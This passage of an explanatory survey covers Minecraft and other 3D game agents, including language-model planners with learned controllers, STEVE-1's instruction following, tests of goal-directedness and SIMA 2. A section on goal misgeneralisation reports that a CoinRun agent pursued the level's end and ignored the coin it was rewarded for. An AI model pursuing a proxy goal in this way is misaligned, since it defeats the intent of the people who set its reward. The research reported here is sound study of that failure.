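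Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in Voyager's library. When they repeatedly retested tasks that Voyager had mastered, its success rate fell quickly as it learned new ones, even though Wang and colleagues had argued that storing skills as code reduces forgetting.

The choice of language model still matters when the loop depends on the model's reasoning. ADAM is an agent that works out what each of 47 hand-written skills needs and produces. It made diamond tools in all three runs with GPT-5-mini but never got past stone tools with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

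### The case for the model

A stronger language model can do much of what Voyager's loop did. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon played together through Mineflayer. They had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, which takes many more steps than getting a diamond. Nobody gave them a list of tasks, a skill library or any advice on how to play. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times before winning after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

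The agents recovered from setbacks that Voyager never faced, because players in this world dropped their items when they died. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender that the team needed to open the portal to the dragon. The drowned agent and a teammate told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

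The agents also changed their method when it failed. The dragon killed them 69 times, and its health kept returning to full. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars were healing the dragon. The team climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one was destroyed.

These agents also had a loop, which called the model again after each program, shortened the record of past work when it grew too long and gave the team a shared memory. Their general instructions were to record lessons, build reusable tools and pursue the objective, but the agents chose their own subgoals and decided what to save and when to give up on an approach. One piece of code they wrote to avoid a crafting fault appears in 655 of their programs, much like a skill in Voyager's library.

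Voyager kept going mainly because of its loop, while GPT-4 supplied the knowledge of what to try next. In the dragon run, persistence depended far more on Gemini, since the loop kept calling the model but did not set its tasks. The evidence for this is a single run, and Faldor and colleagues did not test Gemini in Voyager's loop or without the shared memory, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

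Faldor and colleagues also mention a Claude Opus 5 agent that defeated the dragon alone in September 2026, on a harder difficulty setting but with 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft.

The Gemini team had an advantage because it could see through rock and read the dragon's internal state. When Yi and colleagues took away the view through rock, even the strongest model they tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, found a diamond in only 72% of one-hour runs and never reached the Nether, the underworld that players must visit before they can fight the dragon. With the view restored, it reached the Nether in 52% of runs. People using the restricted tools completed a separate diamond-finding stage in 22 of 30 attempts, while a mid-sized model completed it in 11, so the tools gave enough information to find diamonds, but the model searched less well than people did.

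## What happens when a language planner directs a learned controller?

Voyager's language model wrote programs, and a scripting library did the walking and digging. Other agents also use a language model but replace the library with a trained network. The language model, called the *planner*, names a short-term goal such as "mine 3 logs", and the network, called the *controller*, turns that goal into actions.

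The planner splits the task into subgoals g₁, …, g_K, and the controller chooses action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | oₜ, g_k), given its current observation oₜ and subgoal g_k. The controller may act 20 times a second, while the planner runs only when a subgoal ends or fails. The program checks whether the subgoal has been met, often by looking at the inventory. If the three logs are there, the controller gets the next subgoal. Otherwise, the program can let the controller try again or ask the planner for a new plan.

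### One diamond plan and seven repairs

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEPS, an early agent of this kind. Its planner was Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes code. The paper includes the full exchange between Codex and the rest of the system for the task of obtaining one diamond.

Codex's first plan ended with mining two cobblestones, making a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond with it. This contains two mistakes, because a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones and cannot harvest diamonds. DEPS dealt with the first mistake like this:

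1. The controller completed six steps, then failed to craft the stone pickaxe.
2. The program described the situation in text, listing the steps that had worked and the contents of the inventory.
3. A language model explained the failure: the recipe needs three cobblestones and the agent has two.
4. Codex wrote a new plan that started from the current inventory. It began with mining one more cobblestone.

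The second mistake became clear when the agent tried to mine a diamond with the stone pickaxe. Five more failures followed. The agent had no furnace, then too few cobblestones to make one, then a plan that did not use the crafting table, then too few iron ingots, and finally no sticks. One of the explanations wrongly gave a missing crafting table as the cause. The inventory included one, but the plan had not named it as the tool. The next plan fixed the problem despite this error.

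This diamond took seven new plans, close to the most Codex could handle before the exchange became too long for it. DEPS never found a diamond when Wang, Cai and colleagues allowed five or fewer. That alone is weak evidence that more replanning helps, because they made only 30 attempts at each setting, and an agent that succeeds 0.6% of the time would usually fail all 30. The results for 13 tasks that require iron are more convincing. DEPS succeeded at these tasks 0.6% of the time without replanning, 2.9% with up to five new plans and 12.6% with as many as Codex could handle.

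### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has ten subgoals and the controller completes each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Allowing one retry per subgoal raises the chance of completing each subgoal to 99% and the chance of completing the whole task to about 90%.

Retries help less when a failure kills the agent or leaves it without something it needs. If half of all failures are final, one retry raises the success rate to only 94.5% for each subgoal and 57% for the whole task. Retries also take time, which matters when the episode has a time limit.

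DEPS's controller was well below 90% on several steps of the diamond task.

| Subgoal | Success rate | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mine one oak log | 39% | 30 seconds |
| Mine one cobblestone | 95% | 30 seconds |
| Mine three iron ores | 16% | 2.5 minutes |
| Craft an item at a table | 90% | 30 seconds |
| Smelt an item | 80% | 30 seconds |
| Mine a diamond with an iron pickaxe | 35% | 10 minutes |

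Multiplying these rates, with four items crafted at a table, gives a 1.1% chance of a diamond. DEPS found one in 0.59% of ten-minute episodes. The calculation is rough because it leaves out retries, which would raise the chance, and the need for several logs and the ten-minute limit, which would lower it. Still, a controller with these success rates would rarely find a diamond even if the plan were perfect.

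DEPS found diamonds far less often than VPT, although Wang, Cai and colleagues call its result on par with earlier ones. After reinforcement learning, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes of the same length. Unlike DEPS, VPT was trained specifically for the diamond task.

### From DEPS to HiSTEVE

DEPS also tried to avoid slow plans. When several subgoals were possible, a small network predicted the number of steps μ(g, s) that each subgoal g would take from situation s. The program then chose g with probability

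exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s)),

where the sum covers all the available subgoals. An agent that needs meat would therefore go after a nearby sheep and not a distant cow. Removing this network lowered the average success rate across 71 tasks from 49% to 39%, though it made little difference to diamonds.

Later in 2023, the same team gave its agent a memory in *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023). The agent stores each plan that worked, along with the task and the situation, including what was on the screen. For a new task, the language model works backwards to the items it needs, such as a book, diamonds and obsidian for an enchanting table. The agent then retrieves plans for those items, preferring ones from similar-looking places. JARVIS-1 practised on tasks it chose from a list and collected 425 successful records without any change to its networks' weights.

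JARVIS-1 also checks a plan before acting. The language model works through the steps and predicts the inventory after each one, so it can notice a missing crafting table. This matters most before the agent goes underground, because running out of wood there means a trip back to the surface. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning, compared with more than six for DEPS. In the same tests, JARVIS-1 completed 9.0% of diamond-related tasks and DEPS completed 2.4%.

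That gap reflects the memory, the advance check and other changes together. JARVIS-1's success rates also rose as the number of stored records grew, which is better evidence that the memory helps. In a separate test, retrieving plans by both task and situation worked better than matching the text of the task alone.

*Optimus-2* focused on the controller. Its developers had STEVE-1, the instruction-following network that JARVIS-1 uses as its controller, attempt many short tasks, and kept only the recordings in which it succeeded within two minutes. They trained a new controller on the resulting 25,000 videos, with their matching instructions and actions, and on Baker and colleagues' contractor recordings. The new agent outperformed earlier ones in all seven groups of long tasks. One of these tasks, making an iron sword, has a plan with 12 subgoals.

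All three agents craft with single commands. *HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent of the same name that uses only the screen image, mouse and keyboard. This makes control harder, partly because moving the mouse turns the character's head during normal play but moves a cursor in menus. The controller completed 41% of short tasks when it used the same internal settings and codes for normal play and menus, and 81% when it used separate ones for menus.

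HiSTEVE's planner, GPT-4o, chooses subgoals of types that the controller can handle, each with a time limit. A small network estimates from recent frames whether the subgoal is complete. After two positive estimates in a row, or when time runs out, the controller stops and the program checks the screen. The program then moves on, tries to fix the problem, or requests a new subgoal.

The second check is useful because the small network was wrong about 14% of the time on a test with equal numbers of finished and unfinished subgoals. GPT-5.5, which had no training for this task, was wrong 22% of the time. When the network estimates that a subgoal is finished, the controller only pauses, so a mistake does not immediately go into the record of what the agent has achieved.

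| | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | Optimus-2 | HiSTEVE 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Codex | ChatGPT or GPT-4, with a model that matches the screen to text | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| Controller | Behavioural clone with 42 actions | STEVE-1 | Model with 1.3 billion parameters | Model with seven billion parameters |
| Memory | The current exchange | Plans that worked and where | Past experience in pictures and text | Progress, past attempts, links between subgoals, landmarks |
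| Crafting | Single commands | Single commands | Single commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Result | Diamond: 0.59% | Diamond pickaxe: 6.2%, or 12.5% in an hour | Better than earlier agents on long tasks | Resource and crafting goals: 43% |

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The results in the table come from different tasks run under different conditions. DEPS started with an axe and had ten minutes. Its controller received the agent's position and the types of nearby blocks as well as the picture. JARVIS-1 started its diamond tasks with an iron axe, which speeds up woodcutting. Optimus-2 played with a night-vision effect that brightened dark scenes. HiSTEVE started most of its tasks with nothing, but Tang and colleagues did not test it on obtaining a diamond or report a time limit for its tests. They do report that it can make an iron pickaxe from scratch.

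Wang, Cai and colleagues report that JARVIS-1 is five times as reliable as VPT at making a diamond pickaxe, but they compare JARVIS-1's success rate after 60 minutes (12.5%) with VPT's after 20 (2.5%). VPT reached 3% at 60 minutes, so JARVIS-1's rate was about four times as high at that point, and 2.5 times as high at 20 minutes. Even the 20-minute figure is uncertain, because the list of tasks gives JARVIS-1 a limit of 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The researchers also describe JARVIS-1 as using the native interface, but the game carries out its crafting and smelting directly, whereas VPT had to drag items in menus.

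Giving the agents 60 minutes instead of 20 doubled JARVIS-1's success rate but barely helped VPT. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute this to how the agents responded when their pickaxes wore out. JARVIS-1's planner made a new plan based on the current inventory, and the agent crafted another pickaxe. VPT mined stone with unsuitable tools or made things it didn't need.

JARVIS-1 replaces a broken pickaxe and returns to the search, which is a clear sign of goal-directed behaviour. The planner and the check together produce this behaviour. VPT was at a disadvantage here, though, because it had trained in ten-minute episodes and had little chance to learn what to do after a long time underground.

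### Choosing the right subgoal or carrying it out?

The controller was the main obstacle for DEPS. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced it with one that carried out every feasible subgoal, the success rate for diamonds rose from 0.6% to 60%. The planner failed in the other 40% of attempts. If planning and control failed independently, a perfect planner with the original controller would have found diamonds about 1% of the time.

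With STEVE-1 as the controller, in a different version of the game, the result was 1.8%. The JARVIS-1 and Optimus-2 papers also identify the controller as the bottleneck in agents of this kind.

Replacing the language model had a smaller effect, especially on easy tasks. GPT-4's first plans succeeded in 49% of basic tasks and Codex's in 29%, but with DEPS's explanations and replanning the figures rose to 89% and 80%. On the iron tasks, DEPS succeeded 16% of the time with GPT-4 and 5% with ChatGPT, although Wang, Cai and colleagues describe the results with different language models as almost identical. Some of the difference between GPT-4 and ChatGPT may come from how many rounds of replanning each model could handle.

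Knowledge of Minecraft seems to matter more than the size of the language model. JARVIS-1 performed about equally well with ChatGPT and GPT-4 but much worse with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did about as well as ChatGPT after further training on text about Minecraft.

HiSTEVE's ablations seem to support the opposite conclusion. Reinforcement learning raised its controller's success rate on short tasks from 65% to 81%, but success on long goals stayed at 14.3%. Tang and colleagues then kept the controller and language model fixed and compared two ways of using them. One version ran each subgoal for a set time before returning control to the planner. The other used the full system of completion checks, memory, retries and replanning.

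| | Set time for each subgoal | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Long goals | 10.7% | 25.0% |

This is good evidence that checking and recovery matter, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the earlier ablation, the same controller scored 14.3% on long goals, also without the full system. Compared with that score, the full system raised success by about three quarters rather than more than doubling it.

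The two sets of results are compatible. DEPS's controller failed so often at single steps that better planning could do little to help. HiSTEVE's controller completes most short tasks, so deciding when to stop, retry or move on makes a larger difference.

Short tasks also don't expose all of the controller's weaknesses. In a long run, the controller may put part of a recipe in the crafting grid and then run out of time. The next attempt starts from a half-filled grid, unlike anything in the recordings it learned from. Tang and colleagues list this among HiSTEVE's recurring failures. Better checks can limit the damage, but a controller that could clean up the grid would solve the problem directly. HiSTEVE has not been tested with a perfect controller, as DEPS was, so nobody knows how much of its remaining 75% failure rate is due to control.

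Recovery is still unreliable. Three of the long tasks start with a setback: a tool breaks, the usual fuel is missing or an item is left on the ground. HiSTEVE reached the goal in 14.3% of attempts at these tasks. In other long tasks, it sometimes could not get back to a useful place it had found, and sometimes tried to fix one problem so many times that it had too little time for the rest of the task.

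### Planning and control in one network

A *vision-language-action model* starts as a model of images and text and then learns to produce actions. HiSTEVE's controller is one, but a separate language model chooses its subgoals. JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, both from 2025, are attempts to combine planning and control in a single model. JARVIS-VLA is trained on questions about Minecraft and descriptions of screenshots as well as recorded play, so the network that presses the keys also learns facts about the game. Some models in the OpenHA family produce an intermediate action, such as a short description of what to do, before the key presses and mouse movements.

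Tang and colleagues tested both alongside HiSTEVE on short tasks and on long goals with no list of steps. The averages for each set of tasks are below.

| | Short tasks | Long goals |
|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-VLA | 53% | 4% |
| Best OpenHA model | 65% | 6% |
| HiSTEVE 1.0 | 85% | 25% |

HiSTEVE's better controller explains some of its lead on long goals, but probably not all of it. On a second, larger set of short tasks, the best OpenHA model scored 36.8% and HiSTEVE 37.4%, so the two are closer in basic skill than they appear in the table. HiSTEVE also draws on GPT-4o's knowledge, and Tang and colleagues did not test OpenHA with the same planner and checks. The results therefore favour HiSTEVE's whole system over these particular models, but they do not show that planning and control work better in separate networks.

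Wu and colleagues have already built a stronger controller for menus. Their agent, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, completed 68% of crafting and smelting tasks, while HiSTEVE completed 27% on what appears to be the same benchmark. JARVIS-VLA scored about 25% in both papers, which suggests that the two figures are comparable. Many of HiSTEVE's long runs fail in menus, so giving its planner this controller would be a good test of how much HiSTEVE is still limited by its own controller.

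## Does an agent that follows a goal have one?

When a planner sends a controller the words "chop a tree", the controller usually chops one. It may be trying to get wood, or the words may trigger a habit learned from human players. Both descriptions fit ordinary play, so telling them apart requires an unusual situation. In tests so far, instructed agents have mostly done as asked when the task was short and familiar, and much less often when their habits favored a different action.

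### Steering a clone with captions

Baker and colleagues tried to instruct VPT using what players say as they play. About 17,000 hours of their online video had captions, which sometimes mention what the player is about to do. They split this video into 30-second stretches and used an OpenAI model to turn the captions around each stretch into a list of numbers. Then they trained a VPT model further to predict the player's actions from the picture and those numbers.

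To test the result, the researchers had the model play 1,000 five-minute episodes with each of seven sentences. It gathered substantially more seeds with "I'm going to collect seeds" than with the other sentences. Similar sentences increased the wood or dirt it collected, and "I'm going to explore" made it travel farther. But the researchers could not get it to pick flowers or hunt, and asking for a house had no visible effect.

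Crafting was also hard to steer. Baker and colleagues gave the model an open crafting window and various materials, then asked for a particular item. The request had no significant effect on what it made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it could make a stronger stone one, it often made the stone one, as human players usually would.

As with the instruction to press the red button in Quake, a written instruction in Minecraft is only one clue to what a player would do, and the materials the player has are often a stronger clue.

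### Turning past play into goals

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) made VPT much easier to steer. It used MineCLIP, a model that Fan and colleagues had trained on 640,000 Minecraft clips, each 16 seconds long and paired with the words spoken during it. MineCLIP turns a clip or a sentence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Clips and sentences that match get similar embeddings, so a video of someone cutting down a tree gets an embedding close to that of "chop a tree".

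Lifshitz and colleagues used these embeddings to add goals to recorded play:

1. Pick a random moment between 15 and 200 steps ahead in a recording.
2. Compute the MineCLIP embedding z of the 16 frames that end there.
3. Use z as the goal for every step up to that moment, then pick a later moment and repeat.
4. Train VPT further to minimise −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ).

This method is hindsight relabelling, which Pantograph later used for Pan, and it doesn't require people to describe the recordings. The data was about a month of play, mostly by Baker and colleagues' contractors and partly by VPT. A separate small network learned to turn a sentence's embedding into the embedding of a matching video, starting from 2,000 clips that people had labelled. The computing cost only $60 because VPT and MineCLIP already existed.

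### Amplifying the instruction

Even after this training, STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and played like VPT. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with guidance, the technique Mirror later used to strengthen its captions:

score = (1 + λ) f(o, z) − λ f(o).

Here f(o, z) is the network's score for an action with the goal as input, and f(o) is its score without the goal. The agent is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. The network learned to act without a goal because Lifshitz and colleagues left the goal out 10% of the time during training.

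Suppose an agent makes a wooden pickaxe 10% of the time without an instruction and 20% of the time when asked for one, and otherwise makes a stone one. The instruction raises the odds of a wooden pickaxe from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Setting λ to 6 multiplies the odds by this factor six more times. If the choice were a single action, the odds would become about 32:1, and the agent would make the wooden pickaxe 97% of the time.

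STEVE-1 performed best with λ between about 5 and 7. With guidance, it collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as it did without it. Mirror's setting of w = 7 corresponds to λ = 6.

The table shows how STEVE-1 performed with a relevant text instruction. The captioned VPT model had twice as long to play.

| | Compared with VPT without instructions | Compared with VPT trained on captions |
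|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

The wording of the prompt affected how much STEVE-1 collected. It gathered an average of 9 blocks of dirt when asked to "get dirt", but 27 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways. One of the five asked for "a ton of dirt", so some of the increase may be because STEVE-1 was following an instruction to collect more.

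STEVE-1 had a more basic weakness on longer tasks. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked it for wooden planks, it almost never made any. When they asked for logs first and then planks, it succeeded 70% of the time. Asking it to collect dirt before building a tower raised its success rate from near zero to 50%. The agent could carry out both steps, but when asked only for the second, it did not do the first as preparation.

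STEVE-1 was trained on goals that were never more than ten seconds away, and it performed worse when the gaps were allowed to be much longer. It also has VPT's short memory. *MrSteve* (2024) notes that it therefore has to find a resource by chance, even if it passed one earlier.

### Pointing at a target

It is also hard to specify one object among several with words or a short clip. In tests with tasks such as killing the sheep in the right-hand pen but not those in the left-hand one, STEVE-1 and GROOT succeeded less than 20% of the time on most of them. ROCKET-2, a later agent from some of GROOT's developers, lets a person mark the target in a picture, which can show the scene from the person's own position.

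In *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained ROCKET-2 on the contractors' recordings. They found moments when a player broke, killed or used something, and a program traced that object back through the earlier frames. Any frame that showed the object could then be the marked picture.

Behavioural cloning alone gave an average success rate of 65% on three tasks. Training the network to predict whether the target was in view raised the rate to 71%, and training it to predict the target's position as well raised the rate to 94%. In one demonstration, a person marked a hay bale hidden from the agent behind a house, and ROCKET-2 went round the house and found it. In the comparison with other agents, however, ROCKET-2 did not have to keep track of a target indefinitely, because the program could give it a newly marked picture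 every 90 steps.

### What having a goal could mean

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. By this standard, STEVE-1 has a goal while its prompt lasts. Anyone who knows the prompt is "get dirt" can predict that the agent will dig, without knowing anything about its network.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. Likewise, if STEVE-1 punches a cow in a field of cows, its goal could be to punch a cow or to punch any animal. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed it a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that.

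Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that experiments can rule out some descriptions of an agent's goal but may never narrow them to exactly one. For instance, putting a sheep closer than the cow would rule out one of the two descriptions.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's actions: that it is pursuing a goal with some degree of competence, and that it is acting at random. For a single decision among n actions, it is

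the maximum over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)], with π_β(a | s) proportional to exp(β U(s, a)).

U is how well action a in situation s achieves the goal, E is the average over what the agent actually does, and β is how strongly the imagined goal-seeker favours better actions.

Suppose a controller stands between a tree and a patch of dirt, receives "get wood" or "get dirt" at random, and goes to the right one 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the right choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A controller that always chose correctly would score 0.69. If the goal is defined as wood alone, the 80% controller scores zero, because it goes to the tree only half the time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that an instructed agent can be measured properly only if the definition of its goal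 includes the instruction.

A high score still doesn't show how the agent would behave elsewhere. A controller that always turns left when given the instruction "get wood" would score perfectly if the tree were always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the situations in which the agent was observed, and that changing those situations might separate true goals from accidental ones. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and the calculation may be impractical in a world as large as Minecraft.

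A more demanding account requires an internal state that persists and selects the means to an end. STEVE-1 does poorly by this standard. Its goal persists because a program adds the embedding at every frame, and it did not collect wood when it needed wood for planks. One objection is that people also keep goals outside their heads, as on a shopping list. If the list counts as part of the shopper, perhaps the program that supplies STEVE-1's prompts, or Dreamer 4's list, counts as part of the agent. But a shopper who finds the shop closed can usually work out another way to get the milk, so the selection of means still distinguishes the shopper from the agent.

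Internal states are also hard to identify. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for them in a language model that moved through small mazes. They trained *probes*, small networks that extract particular information from a larger network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and its destination were, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. The agent's actions broadly agreed with this information, which is better evidence of a goal than success at the maze alone. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, and an intervention is needed to show that the agent uses it.

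### Taking the instruction away

Some of the most direct tests use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, the same kind of model as HiSTEVE's controller. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in simulation. In some tests they removed the instruction, and in others they asked for a different task in a familiar scene.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
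|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instruction: completes the usual task | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| No instruction: completes the usual task | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| New instruction: completes the new task | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| New instruction: completes the usual task anyway | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed most of its usual tasks without any instruction, so it had been given no goal to remember. The scene was enough to trigger the behaviour that had gone with it in training. When several tasks shared one scene, its success without instructions fell to 10%. *LangForce* (2026) similarly reports that a robot model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a version that had them. A high success rate on instructed tasks can therefore be poor evidence that an agent follows instructions.

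The new instructions conflicted with the models' habits, as the request to VPT for a wooden pickaxe did, and the models usually followed their habits. Lack of skill explains some of the failures. When Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the familiar task from one set of scenes, average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to only 40%. Guidance like STEVE-1's also raised π₀.₅'s success at new tasks, from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the actions without an instruction.

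*CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a test in which an agent can rely less on habit. An agent modelled on STEVE-1 plays Crafter, starting with the materials for a requested item and with only ten steps to make or place it. It beat an uninstructed clone, most clearly on items the clone rarely made by chance, which is good evidence that it followed the instruction. But when it started with nothing, it never made an iron pickaxe, and adding a planner raised its success rate to between 22% and 44%. The ten-step test doesn't require the agent to choose the means to a goal, which this agent did poorly.

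Another useful test would be to remove the instruction halfway through a task. A person sent to fetch wood would carry on, but STEVE-1 would probably return to VPT's default behavior once its few seconds of memory ran out. In the closest experiment, Lifshitz and colleagues had STEVE-1 gather dirt, then changed the prompt to building a tower, and it quickly started building. This shows that STEVE-1 follows the current prompt closely, but a cooperative person would also change tasks when asked, so the experiment does not show whether the agent can keep a goal without the prompt.

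### Moving the target

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. An agent whose goal is the requested object should reach for its new position. Five of the six robot models they tested almost always reached for the old position. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

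Zhang and colleagues then examined π₀.₅'s internal workings to find out why it usually failed. When they moved a wine bottle, the part of the network that processes the bottle's name shifted its attention to the new position, but the arm still mostly went to the old one. The instruction can affect the arm's movement through the image, which shows where the named object is now, or directly, by triggering the movement that went with those words in training.

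They blocked each route in turn, using a stricter count that left out reaches that might have been lucky. With both routes open, π₀.₅ reached the moved object 29 times in 200. With the image route blocked, it never reached the object, and with the direct route blocked, it did so 64 times. The model was therefore using the object's real position, but a habit tied to the words usually overrode it. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object 199 times in 200.

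This matters for the internal-state account because information about the target was present and affected the arm, but did not usually control it. It also suggests a limit of ordinary guidance, which amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the habit. Zhang and colleagues instead amplified the image route and suppressed the direct one, which raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% in a larger test.

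### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent trained with rewards can also learn the wrong goal, even when the reward is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward in training. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is an agent playing CoinRun, a two-dimensional game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin.

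The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned just as much. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it generally ignored the coin. More varied training can prevent this. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

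It is less clear that the original agent had the goal of reaching the end. *CoinRun* (2023) compares it with a simple program that picks at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, and it may have gained that only by learning to avoid monsters and lava. A level that ends on the left would help distinguish a goal of reaching the end from a habit of going right.

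### What happens after success

An agent with a goal should also change its behaviour once it reaches that goal. Psychologists use this idea to separate goals from habits in animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let the rats eat until they are full and test whether they still press the lever when it gives no food. Rats with moderate training press less, as they would if they were pressing to get food, but rats with extensive training keep pressing out of habit.

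Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test on their maze agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key.

Given the prompt "get dirt", STEVE-1 kept collecting dirt until the prompt changed. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the prompt doesn't specify an amount. But STEVE-1 also had little chance to learn when to stop, because during training each goal was replaced as soon as the player in the recording reached it.

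An experimenter could give an agent an iron pickaxe at the start and ask for a diamond. An agent that makes tools to get the diamond should go straight underground, while one that has only learned the usual order of steps might stop to make a wooden pickaxe first.

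## Do the findings hold in other 3D worlds?

Most of the agents discussed so far were trained and tested in Minecraft, which may make recorded play and language models look more useful than they would be in other games. Most games have far less video online. Minecraft players have also written down every recipe, and the recipes largely determine the order of play, so a language model can list most of the steps to a diamond before the agent starts playing. In a new or obscure game, the agent would have to discover those steps by playing.

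### From SIMA to SIMA 2

In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that follows short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in many 3D games, using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. It understood only the vocabulary in its training recordings, and it could not reason about its actions or reply.

DeepMind described its successor in *SIMA 2* (2025). The new agent starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model, and then goes through three kinds of training:

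1. It imitates human play in three research simulations and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. For some recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. For others, players described their actions afterwards.
2. It imitates a smaller set of recordings to which a larger Gemini model has added reasoning and dialogue. Some of these show the player standing still once the task is done.
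3. It practises tasks in the same ten environments and earns a reward when an automatic check confirms success.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in these environments and nearly as often as experienced human players. The human players had the same time limits as SIMA 2, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still weak at fighting and gathering resources.

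Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the ten environments, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%. General models have since improved a great deal. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on a benchmark of Minecraft instructions, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% of the tasks, more than any of the agents trained specially to play games. The two tests are too different to show how much Gemini improved, but general training now seems to provide much of the skill it lacked in 2025.

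### Two games that SIMA 2 had not practised

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on two games that it had kept out of the agent's training. One was Minecraft, where the test used 50 kinds of task from Fan and colleagues' suite. The other was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024. Gemini's training data probably contained a lot about Minecraft and very little about ASKA. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both games, so its advantage does not depend on the game being famous.

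In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, including harvesting coal and fighting zombies. SIMA completed two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. SIMA's developers suspect that Minecraft's abstract, blocky look and the agent's lack of knowledge about the game held it back. Like SIMA 2, SIMA had learned from several games, so that experience alone was not enough to do well in Minecraft. SIMA 2 has a different base model, more training data and added reinforcement learning, but nobody tested these changes separately in the two new games.

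On their first attempt, people who had never played the two games succeeded in about 19% of tasks in a smaller set of 16 for Minecraft and 32% in a smaller set of 25 for ASKA. *SIMA 2* warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's. People often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, which first-attempt scores don't measure.

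### Five other recipes

*Game-TARS* (2025) and *Lumine* (2025), both from the Chinese company ByteDance, describe agents that start from vision-language models and then learn to imitate human play. Game-TARS learned from hundreds of games and Lumine from one, the fantasy adventure Genshin Impact. NitroGen, by Magne and colleagues, and the model by Yue and colleagues also imitate human play in multiple games. Script2Play, by Liu and colleagues, imitates computer programs instead of people.

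| Agent | What it learned from | Reinforcement learning | Result in games outside its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite, then human play in ten environments | Yes | 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task |
| Game-TARS | A vision-language model, then over 20,000 hours of human play | No | Average reward of 14.5 in the shooter ViZDoom (GPT-5: 11.3) |
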